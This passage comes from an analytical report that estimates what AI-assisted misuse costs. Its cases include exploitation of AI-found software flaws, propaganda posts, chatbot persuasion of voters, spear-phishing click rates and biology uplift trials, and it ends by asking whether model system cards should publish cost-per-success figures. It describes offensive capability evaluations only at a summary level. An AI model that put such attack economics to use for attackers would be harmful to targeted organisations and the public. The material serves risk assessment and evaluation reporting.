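Data on real attacks avoid these guesses, but they record the effects of everything that changed, not only AI. Figures from just before the recent surge in AI-found flaws show what share of attacks could be directly affected if flaws became cheaper to find. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, Verizon's 2025 report found that 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, compared with 22% for misused login details and 16% for phishing. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found that exploitation was the starting point in 33% of the cases where it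 could identify one.

If breaches that begin with exploitation doubled and nothing else changed, the total would rise by 20% on Verizon's figures or 33% on Mandiant's. The rise would be smaller if some attackers switched from stolen passwords to software flaws. It could be larger if flaws that cost less to find attracted new attackers or helped existing ones go further once inside a network.

By July 2026, people had found enough software flaws with AI's help to check how often attackers had exploited them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), identified 1,061 published flaws of this kind, of which attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%). For all software flaws, the number newly exploited in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number newly published. Garrity concluded that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to be exploited.

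The two percentages are not fully comparable, because the 1.4% counts every flaw that attackers first exploited in those six months, including some published years earlier. Garrity's totals of 495 newly exploited flaws and a 1.4% ratio imply about 35,000 newly published ones. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, which is 0.6% of 35,000. They had therefore already exploited between 0.6% and 1.4% of the flaws published in that half-year. If most of the AI-found flaws were recent, attackers may have used them more often than other flaws of the same age. The AI-found rate is also imprecise, since it is based on only 14 cases and has a 95% interval of 0.7% to 2.2%.

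A bigger problem is that this dataset includes a flaw only if someone publishes it and credits AI, which researchers and software companies do but criminals don't. The 1.3% therefore measures how often attackers exploit flaws that other people found with AI and disclosed. It doesn't measure how many flaws attackers have found with their own AI, or how often AI helped them exploit a flaw that a person had found.

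Google's figures two months later looked more worrying. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds, from 11 to 18. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives the growth as almost 100%, so the size of the increase depends on the periods compared.

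VulnCheck's count rose much less, by 10% over the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. VulnCheck also found more than three times as many exploited flaws as Google did, in a shorter period, so the companies are clearly counting different things. Both trends could be right, particularly if exploitation accelerated in July and August, after VulnCheck's data end.

AI-found flaws may also be more serious than others. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of AI-found flaws allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this share is higher than for other flaws. The difference may partly reflect what people ask AI to look for, since a researcher who pays for a search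 has good reason to aim it at the worst flaws.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a rise in AI-assisted attacks. This is more direct evidence that attackers use AI than any count of exploited flaws. But AI-assisted attacks can rise without total attacks rising, if existing criminals use AI for work they used to do themselves. Showing that lower costs had caused more harm would require figures for all attacks and losses, with and without AI, over the same period.

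### Why attackers may not need more flaws

Attackers already ignore most published flaws. If they exploit only one or two in every hundred, another thousand flaws may not help them much, however cheap they are to find. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* points out that known flaws, stolen login details, exposed equipment and insiders can all be cheaper ways into a system than developing a new exploit.

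AI may help attackers more by speeding up attacks on flaws that already have a fix than by finding new ones. It can compare a program's code before and after a fix to locate the flaw and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google quoted by Greig, suggests that attackers may find this easier or more efficient than discovering zero-days. Garrity's data are consistent with that account, but they can't establish that AI was responsible. The median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%.

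Some criminals do look for new flaws. The Next Web reported on a group that had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit and planned to use it against many targets at once. Google discovered the exploit before the attack and worked with the software's maker to disclose the flaw. Because the attack never happened, it doesn't appear in any damage figures, so low damage doesn't show that attackers lack the capability.

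Attacks may be limited more by the supply of skilled people than by the supply of flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that vulnerable companies far outnumber the people trained to attack them, and that well-paid software jobs and the fear of arrest keep the number of attackers down. If this is right, an AI system that only finds flaws leaves the main limit in place, while one that carries out a whole attack removes it. The cost of a completed attack, such as the $168 run on Zero Energy, would then predict future harm better than the cost of a finding, which is several steps lower on the cost ladder.

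Delays may also explain part of the gap. Attackers often start to exploit a flaw months or years after it is published, and investigators can take even longer to notice the attacks. Garrity warns that it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up with the rise in published flaws. VulnCheck's data also end in June, before the models that took over Zero Energy existed in their current form. A low exploitation rate in mid-2026 is therefore weak evidence about the rate in 2027.

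### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use the same cheap methods to find flaws and then fix them. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of what happens when both attackers and defenders invest more. When both sides invest little, an increase tends to help the attacker, because the defender has probably missed whatever the attacker finds. An increase tends to help the defender when both already invest a lot, because a program has a finite number of flaws and the defender can eventually fix nearly all of them.

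A small calculation shows the pattern. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, each side has some chance of finding each one independently, and the defender fixes its findings at once. An attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses:

usable flaws = 10 × attacker's chance × (1 − defender's chance)

| Attacker's chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if the defender's chance is the same | Usable flaws if the defender's chance stays at 10% |
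|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 8.1 |

The number of usable flaws rises ninefold when only the attacker improves, but when both sides improve together, the attacker gains at first and then loses the whole gain. Two sides that use the same AI model will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps a defender who runs it first. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security products business, similarly predicts a "critical window of risk" while people repair existing software, before AI eventually makes code harder to exploit than ever.

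Garrity thinks that, for now, giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers. The evidence so far is compatible with that, but someone still has to write, test and install each fix. The *Bugonomics* paper argues that AI shifts the bottleneck from finding flaws to reviewing reports and releasing repairs, especially in open-source projects, where the number of people doing this work doesn't grow with the number of reports.

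Installing fixes also takes time, and a faster attacker gains most from people who are slow to install them. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days after a fix was released to build an exploit for the flaw, and AI cuts that to three.

| Organisation installs the fix after | Days exposed when the exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed when it takes 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 0 | 11 |
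| 60 days | 30 | 57 |

An organisation that takes two weeks to install security updates is no longer safe, even though its own practice hasn't changed. In a UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks. For the rest, even defensive use of AI adds risk, because each flaw that a researcher finds and a vendor fixes gives attackers another one to study.

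Murphy and Stone call such companies "trailing-edge organisations". Many spend little on security because they assume nobody will bother to attack them, so Chlipala's point about neglected software applies to whole companies too. If an attack costs $1,000 and brings in $800 on average, a criminal motivated by money won't attack. Once the cost falls to $500, that company and every other company like it become worth attacking. Well-defended companies may see little change at first, because attacking them still costs more than it brings in or because they use AI to repair their own software.

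The targets of recent attacks give this some support. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 163 of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026, a third of the total, were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites. That share was larger than in the past. Many of the flaws were in plugins for WordPress, which small organisations often use. But Garrity notes that exploited WordPress flaws began to rise in 2024, when security companies started cataloguing more plugin flaws, so better records explain part of the increase.

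If small organisations do suffer first, the usual statistics may be slow to show it. Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations, and a small company may not notice an intrusion or hire anyone to investigate it. A better test would follow a random sample of small organisations over several years and record their losses, how quickly they install updates and, where possible, whether attackers used AI.

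## Persuasion, fraud and biological weapons

Changed opinions, successful frauds and weapons are harder to count than software flaws, which a test can confirm automatically. They are also harder to price, because the people who produce them rarely publish what they charge, while experts who look for software flaws charge by the hour. Researchers have still compared the cost of AI with the cost of human work for propaganda, political campaigning and phishing. In biology they have mostly measured success rates instead.

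### What a propaganda post costs

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares having people write all the short social media posts for a covert influence campaign with having a language model draft them for people to approve, lightly edit or reject.

| Variable | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person writes per hour | 5 to 25 |
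| α | How many times faster a person reviews a draft than writes a post | 2 to 10 |
| IC | Cost of running the model for one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p | Share of drafts that are usable | Varied from 0 to 1 |

AI is cheaper when

(w ÷ (α × L) + IC) ÷ p < w ÷ L

The left side is the cost of generating and reviewing one draft, divided by the share of drafts that are usable. The right side is the cost of a human-written post. Musser took the wages and output from job adverts and press reports about Russian operations, and the range of reviewing speeds from studies of programmers using AI coding tools.

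With w, L, α and IC in the middle of their ranges, a post written by a person costs about 36 cents. A reviewed AI draft costs about 7 cents, including 1 cent for the model. Each usable post therefore costs about 9 cents if three in four drafts are usable, but AI saves almost nothing if only one in five is.

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges and found that AI starts to save money, on average, when 25% of drafts are usable, with a 95% interval of 12% to 51%. Most of that uncertainty came from reviewing speed. With 75% of drafts usable, a propagandist would save an expected $3 million over 10 million posts, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

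Current models would almost certainly pass the 25% mark for short posts. But even if the model were free and every draft usable, reviewing would still cost about 6 cents per post, so dropping the reviewer now saves more than any cut in the model's price. Musser expected most campaigns to keep reviewers, except those that only want to distract people with a flood of posts. By 2023, networks of Twitter accounts had posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which suggests that some operators weren't reading the drafts.

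Musser also estimated how much a provider could raise a propagandist's costs by detecting misuse and closing accounts. If the only alternative is human writers, perfect monitoring could add as much as $3.5 million to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts. Under the post-AI baseline, where the propagandist can switch to an open model that is 90% as reliable, monitoring adds less than $250,000.

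All these figures cover only the writing. Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts is often more expensive, and the formula doesn't measure whether anyone reads or believes the posts.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Other researchers have measured whether AI changes opinions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this work, describes experiments in three countries in which short dialogues with AI shifted voters' preferences, and part of the effect lasted over a month. To calculate what such a shift costs, a researcher also has to know how much it costs to get a voter's attention.

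Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated both. Their first survey experiment randomly assigned 5,198 people to one of three experiences:

- an unrelated video
- a three-minute video of a teacher who supported in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants
- a text conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy

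Compared with the unrelated video, the teacher and the chatbot each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three political issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

The difference in cost therefore comes from reaching people. Campaign professionals told the researchers that online video adverts cost about $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each. People in the survey had to watch the video and pay attention, so Chen and colleagues assumed that a real advert would have only 1% of the lasting 5-point effect. One viewer in 2,000 would then change their mind, at a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

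For the chatbot, they tried three ways of recruiting people and assumed that every conversation would have the full 5-point effect.

| How they recruited people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

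The chatbot's advantage depends on discounting the adverts by 99% without discounting the conversations. The remaining 1% was the lowest of 12 experts' estimates, which had a median of 14% and a maximum of 60%. The next table shows the costs under other assumptions.

| Share of the survey effect that adverts keep | Share that chatbots keep | Adverts, per persuaded voter | Chatbots, per persuaded voter |
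|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |

Adverts are cheaper than all three chatbot methods if they keep more than about 2% of their survey effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's real effect. Some difference in the discounts is reasonable, because someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an advert to end. But 29 of the 102 people in the paid Meta test wrote only one message, and leaving them out raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73.

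Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, or 1% to 2% of the total cost. A cheaper model would therefore barely reduce the cost per voter persuaded, while one that was twice as persuasive would halve it.

The $48 price also applies to only a limited number of people. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. Even with the 1% assumption, a month of YouTube adverts would persuade about 21,000. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods. They counted voters as persuaded if they changed their view of a policy, and didn't test whether anyone voted differently.

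### What a phishing click costs

Fraud is easier to value because the attacker wants money. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of generating a personalised phishing email with GPT-3.5 at less than a cent, but didn't compare that with what a human writer achieves. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured both AI and human performance in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They sent each of 101 volunteers, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing, one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked the link.

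The last two columns below are calculated from their click rates, times and running costs, with labour priced at the average hourly wage in the United States ($34.55) or Russia ($5.47).

| Kind of email | Click rate | Human time per email | Cost per click, US wage | Cost per click, Russian wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 11.5% | 15 minutes | $75 | $12 |
| Human experts | 54.2% | 30 minutes | $32 | $5.06 |
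| AI with human editing | 56.0% | 4 minutes 24 seconds | $4.61 | $0.81 |
| AI alone | 53.8% | 1 minute | $1.16 | $0.26 |

Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, which makes a click worth about $3.20. At either wage, the human experts then lose money and AI alone makes money. They used 2.35%, the median conversion rate in legitimate online marketing, because nobody had a credible figure for fraud. At the lowest conversion rate they considered, a click is worth 82 cents, and AI alone would lose money at the US wage.

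Human editing isn't worth its cost on these figures. It adds 2.2 percentage points to the click rate for about $1.96 more per email at the US wage, or $89 per extra click. But each group had only about 25 people, so the difference in click rates could easily be due to chance.

A bigger problem with the human baseline is that Heiding and colleagues sent everyone in that group the same expert email but counted 30 minutes of work for each recipient. They based the time partly on a separate exercise in which they researched four people by hand and wrote each a personal email. If the one email sent to all 25 people took 30 minutes in total, the human cost falls to about $1.29 per click at the US wage and 22 cents at the Russian wage, roughly the same as AI alone. They argue that a shared email would work less well on a large and varied group. That is plausible, but AI would then have an advantage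 only when one email doesn't suit everyone, and the experiment didn't test such a group.

Building the AI tool also took about 260 hours, valued at $16,120. At the Russian wage and the median conversion rate, an attacker would have to target 10,213 people to recover that cost. A criminal who can buy or copy such a tool needs far fewer targets.

The researchers judged that 71% of the 2024 AI emails needed no changes, up from 25% a year earlier. An earlier cost analysis, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), had assumed that AI could research victims at negligible cost. By 2024 the whole process, from research to finished email, cost about 4 cents in model fees.

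### Trials in biology

Studies of AI and biological weapons usually measure how much AI helps a person, which researchers call uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials from 2023 to 2026 by sample size, design, statistical method and main finding. The findings are mostly differences in scores or success rates rather than costs.

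AI has helped novices most with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also outperformed experts without it on three of the four question sets with expert scores. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus.

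The largest public trial in a physical laboratory found much less. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

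Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

These results are too uncertain for the cost formula to give a useful answer. Both groups had the same laboratory and the same number of sessions, so the main difference in cost is the bill for the AI models. On the central estimates, the AI group cost more and completed less. But the 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut completions by about three-quarters or more than doubled them. The cost per extra completion could therefore be almost anything.

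The trial also tested models that are now out of date. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined one task that combined planning on a computer with work at the bench, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as making the right choice at the planning stage, of whom 12 (21%) went on to succeed. According to laboratory notebooks, only 29 had used a plan that could work, which raises the success rate at the bench to as much as 41%. Bad advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures that had looked like poor practical skill, and newer models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

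The reanalysis comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. A week earlier, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak had argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that laboratory inexperience is a weak protection against misuse. Only a new trial can show how much the better advice helps. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running one every six months and says that the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff rather than of money.

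Some developers now compare their models with a competitor's. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Comparing two AI models can't establish that, because both could help equally. A third group with only the internet would have shown how well novices plan without AI.

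### Why a price per result fails for biological weapons

A larger trial would give a more precise estimate of the cost of completing a laboratory task, but that task is only part of an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a failure at any stage can end the attempt. Suppose a project has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole project then has about a 3% chance of success, which rises to about 6% if AI makes one stage certain. You can't infer the cost of the whole project from the cost of help with one stage, especially if the other stages are the expensive ones.

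The formula also lacks a cost for the non-AI alternative. A biologist's salary isn't that cost, because a terrorist may be unable to hire an expert at any wage (see the discussion of comparators).

The largest difficulty with biological attacks is that they are rare and catastrophic, so an evaluator can't run one a thousand times and divide the total cost by the number of successes, as they could with a hacking test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* says that estimates for rare or new catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range.

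If AI raised the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, expected harm would rise by $10 million a year. If that estimated increase in probability could be 100 times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from $100,000 to $1 billion a year. Knowing exactly how much the AI assistance costs would barely narrow that range.

Researchers can instead ask people to judge the risk directly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. They then examined how the participants' views of biological risk changed once they knew the results. Such judgements are still guesses, but they concern the outcome that matters. Researchers could also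 measure time, as in the time-cost curve that Clymer and colleagues proposed, because a trial can record how long people with and without AI take to reach the same stage.

### Which attacks suit the measure

To use the formula, evaluators must be able to count the results, because the count is the denominator. They must also be able to repeat the attempts, because one success or failure gives almost no information about the average cost. The non-AI alternative must have a known price. Finally, the harm from each result must be limited, so that evaluators can use the number of results to help estimate the total damage.

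| Result | Countable? | Repeatable? | Priced alternative? | Limited harm per result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes, for actors who can hire experts or run tools | Usually |
| Propaganda post | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuaded voter | Only as an average across a group | Yes | Yes | Usually, unless the election is very close |
| Phishing click | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
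| Biological attack | Too rare | No | Often not | No |

A propaganda post meets all four conditions, but the price of producing one is a poor guide to harm because most posts may persuade nobody. Persuading a voter is closer to the harm but harder to measure, and its estimated price depends on assumptions about attention. Evaluators often have to choose between a result that is easy to price and one that matters, and they should report which one they priced.

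The conditions can also hold for one attack and fail for another of the same kind. Heiding and colleagues left politically motivated phishing out of their calculation because they couldn't put a value on it. Their example was the 2016 email that gave attackers access to the messages of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Such an email may cost no more to write than one that steals $136, so the two would count equally in an average cost per click.

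## The case for and against publishing the figure

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, mostly give success rates for tests of dangerous capabilities. Irregular names two exceptions. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the average cost per attempt and per success on one cyber benchmark, and OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, gave the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

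### What system cards contain in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, its highest level of concern. To assess misuse, OpenAI asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attack requires. But the only cost figure in the text of the cyber results is relative. Irregular estimated that each success with the new model cost about a third as much in model fees as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

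Knowing that the price of a success fell to a third tells readers little about who can afford an attack if they don't know the original price. A fall from $3,000 to $1,000 could bring in new attackers, but a fall from $30 to $10 would hardly matter. The saving would also disappear if the new model's tokens cost three times as much as the older model's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* calls successful runs "substantially less expensive" than before, but it also gives no dollar figure.

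OpenAI compares the cyber scores with those of its previous model, not with people or conventional tools. In biology, it does compare Astra with both. Astra scored 48.4% on a test about faulty laboratory procedures, above the 80th percentile of 36.4% among twelve experts with PhDs. In a DNA-design test, Astra beat a free design program only 11% of the time. Neither comparison includes a price, but both show that a developer can include a non-AI comparator in a system card.

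OpenAI reports hours instead of dollars for its most realistic cyber tests. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser build that lacked some of its normal protections, then another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra could use up to 64 subagents at once, so readers can't estimate the cost from the time.

Other recent cards also emphasise thresholds or comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic compares the cyber results of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with older Claude models' results in the summary of their card. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main conclusion of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

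UK AISI comes closer to publishing both halves of a cost comparison. It plots models' progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network against the tokens they use, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, or $1,200 at $60 an hour. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a range test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading unless the model finished the attack, and according to AISI, the first model to do so was Claude Mythos Preview, in a result published in April 2026.

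### What readers would gain

Publishing the figure would make a low success rate less likely to falsely reassure people. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat even a challenge with a 1.7% success rate as practically solved when the cost is manageable.

Reports should also state the amount spent on failed attempts, because a success would cost at least that much. Neither Irregular's report on Astra nor OpenAI's card gives this amount for the seven hardest challenges, which Astra failed.

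A success rate can't show further improvement once it reaches 100%. OpenAI reports that Astra reached that score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. A cost figure would still show progress if a later model matched that score for less money. However, the cost of exploiting known flaws may understate the cost of exploiting new ones. On one task, for example, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then used a different published flaw from memory.

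Publishing prices also shows the risk from cheaper models. By The Decoder's figures, $1,000 would pay for 11 full range tests with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2, or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the cheapest model can complete the attack even occasionally, an attacker could afford to keep trying until it succeeds. Evaluators could likewise base their spending limits on what a particular attacker could pay. Irregular considers attacks that cost $100 or even $1,000 to be within reach of groups with limited resources.

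Publishing the figure would make it easier to test claims that a model provides no meaningful uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed 12 companies' policies and found that all scored below 25% on defining how much risk the companies would accept. The policies often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. If a developer instead stated that, for a group with $5,000, its model finds no more flaws in a given program than a fuzzer does, anyone with the program, the model and a fuzzer could check the claim.

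### Attackers who can't afford to fail

Some attackers care little about the price of an attempt. A state agency that tries to enter one ministry's network risks alerting the defenders, causing a political crisis or permanently losing that means of access. Irregular accepts that such an attacker may care more about a high chance of success within a few attempts than about cost.

Suppose one model costs $40 per run and succeeds 4% of the time, and another costs $600 per run and succeeds 60% of the time. Both cost $1,000 per success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of closing the way in, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability

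p ÷ [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]

| Chance that a failure closes the way in | Eventual success, 4% model | Eventual success, 60% model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 29% | 94% |
| 50% | 8% | 75% |
| 100% | 4% | 60% |

The two models are equally useful to a criminal who can fail without consequences, but not to the state agency. This is a reason to publish success rates alongside costs, as Irregular proposes, rather than to leave costs out.

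Evaluators would also have to measure detection. UK AISI says its ranges lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. Irregular tests evasion separately, and the two OpenAI models scored almost the same, with 52% for Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who fears detection may care more about that lack of progress than about a two-thirds fall in cost.

### Rare, new and uncertain results

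An average can hide a catastrophic result among many trivial ones. OpenAI's worst-case scenarios include an exploit that spreads by itself across a widely used system. Suppose a search costs $10,000 and finds 100 flaws, one of which makes such an exploit possible. The average is $100 per flaw, but an attacker who wants that kind of flaw should expect to pay about $10,000. Because this estimate is based on a single case, its 95% interval is roughly $1,800 to $395,000.

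Reporting findings by severity, and describing the worst separately, would solve part of this problem, but it wouldn't help with a catastrophic result too rare to appear in the test.

Another objection is that a first-ever capability has no comparator. Often, though, the result is new only for AI. People were selling browser exploits long before Astra built one. If neither people nor tools have achieved the result, an evaluator can report the AI's full cost alongside people's earlier failed efforts, as in the HAWK example.

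Dollar figures can also look more precise than they are, but evaluators already publish success rates, and a rate of 1.7% is no more certain than the $224 calculated from it. Evaluators can report an interval to show the uncertainty due to chance, and Irregular recommends adding a safety margin for attackers with better tools than the evaluators had. They could also publish a price band, such as $100 to $1,000, which would be less precise but still show whether a small group could pay.

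### Choosing a flattering figure

A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a strong non-AI alternative in the comparison, while a company that sells AI security testing benefits from an expensive one, such as a team of consultants. Either can also choose the spending cap, the human testers and whether to count triage.

Existing safety policies give some grounds for this worry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 companies against 65 criteria, with totals ranging from 8% to 34%. The reviewers found vague phrases such as "may consider" in important decisions, and commitments that had weakened without a clear explanation. They also warned that companies that measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together. The scores cover only what companies wrote, so they can't show whether any company reported its test results dishonestly.

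The law may even give companies a reason to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework. A company that promises to add safeguards once an attack costs less than $1,000 takes on more legal risk than one that promises safeguards "as appropriate", because a court can check whether it kept the specific promise.

Keeping the figure private doesn't remove these incentives, because developers still choose comparators when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Publication at least lets outsiders see the choice. Developers could make the choice harder to manipulate by naming the comparator before the test and letting an independent evaluator calculate the costs.

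### Secrecy and the cost of human baselines

A list of prices could tell criminals which model to use. Secrecy offers little protection for short tasks, because criminals can find out for themselves. According to an AISI report quoted by Slashdot, GPT-5.5 solved one particularly difficult reverse-engineering challenge for $1.73. Secrecy may matter more when the search is expensive, because an attacker who would hesitate to risk $20,000 on an untested method might go ahead after reading that it worked.

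Developers already publish some dangerous results without the details. OpenAI described Astra's browser attack but withheld the product's name, its configuration and the method. It also keeps a fuller report on its safeguards private. A developer could similarly publish a range of costs and give the exact figures to governments and trusted evaluators.

Human baselines are also expensive, and they can become outdated quickly. The ARTEMIS study paid its ten testers $20,000 in total. Participants in RAND's study of hacking challenges had access to 2025 chatbots, so their results became outdated as AI improved. A baseline of people without AI should last longer, and developers could share it if they kept the tasks secret. A $20,000 baseline used for ten models would cost $2,000 per model.

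Evaluators who can't afford human testers can ask experts to estimate the hours instead, as AISI did, and label the result as an estimate. Irregular suggests spending on evaluation in proportion to the damage misuse could cause. By that standard, $20,000 is a small sum to spend evaluating a model that might help someone attack critical infrastructure.

### What medicine did about selective reporting

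Drug companies often pay for studies of their own products, so health economists have long had to deal with comparisons that flatter the product. One response is CHEERS 2022, a checklist of 28 items that authors should report. These include the options they compared and why they chose them, the dates of their prices, how uncertainty affects the results, and their funding and conflicts of interest.

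CHEERS also requires authors to state whether they wrote an analysis plan and where to find it. A plan written in advance is the most direct protection against selective reporting, because readers can see whether the authors changed the comparator after they knew the results. But a study without a plan can still comply if the authors report that they didn't write one.

NICE helped develop an extension for AI after a review of economic studies of AI in healthcare found poor input data, conflicts of interest, opaque reporting and unclear descriptions of what the AI did. In *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence*, Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues describe surveying experts in three rounds, then adding ten items and expanding eight of the original ones. Authors now have to state which version of the AI they studied, whether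 it changes as it learns, and what it costs to buy, install and maintain.

Elvidge and colleagues tried the checklist on nine published studies and found five items that none of the studies reported adequately. Part of the gap may concern AI that learns during use, which nobody had yet observed in these products. They also acknowledge that they tested the checklist only for reviewing finished studies, so the trial can't show whether authors who follow it write better reports.

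STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological evaluations, is more specific than CHEERS about human baselines but less specific about money. An evaluator needs both standards. For example, the description of the baseline in OpenAI's laboratory test gives the number of experts and their qualifications, but not how long they worked or what they were paid.

### A minimum report

The table below combines parts of CHEERS and STREAM with Irregular's advice, and adds items that would prevent the errors found in earlier comparisons. It is not an existing standard. Its entries extend the hypothetical example in which an AI agent finds nine flaws for $5,000 and a fuzzer finds four for $2,000.

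| Item | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Threat actor | A criminal group with $10,000 that wants flaws in one program and can fail without being caught |
| Comparator and reason | A fuzzer, because the group can run one but can't afford the $30,000 human team |
| All costs, with date and token counts | $1,500 for 300 million tokens at prices on 1 December 2026, $3,000 for 50 hours of triage, $500 for set-up |
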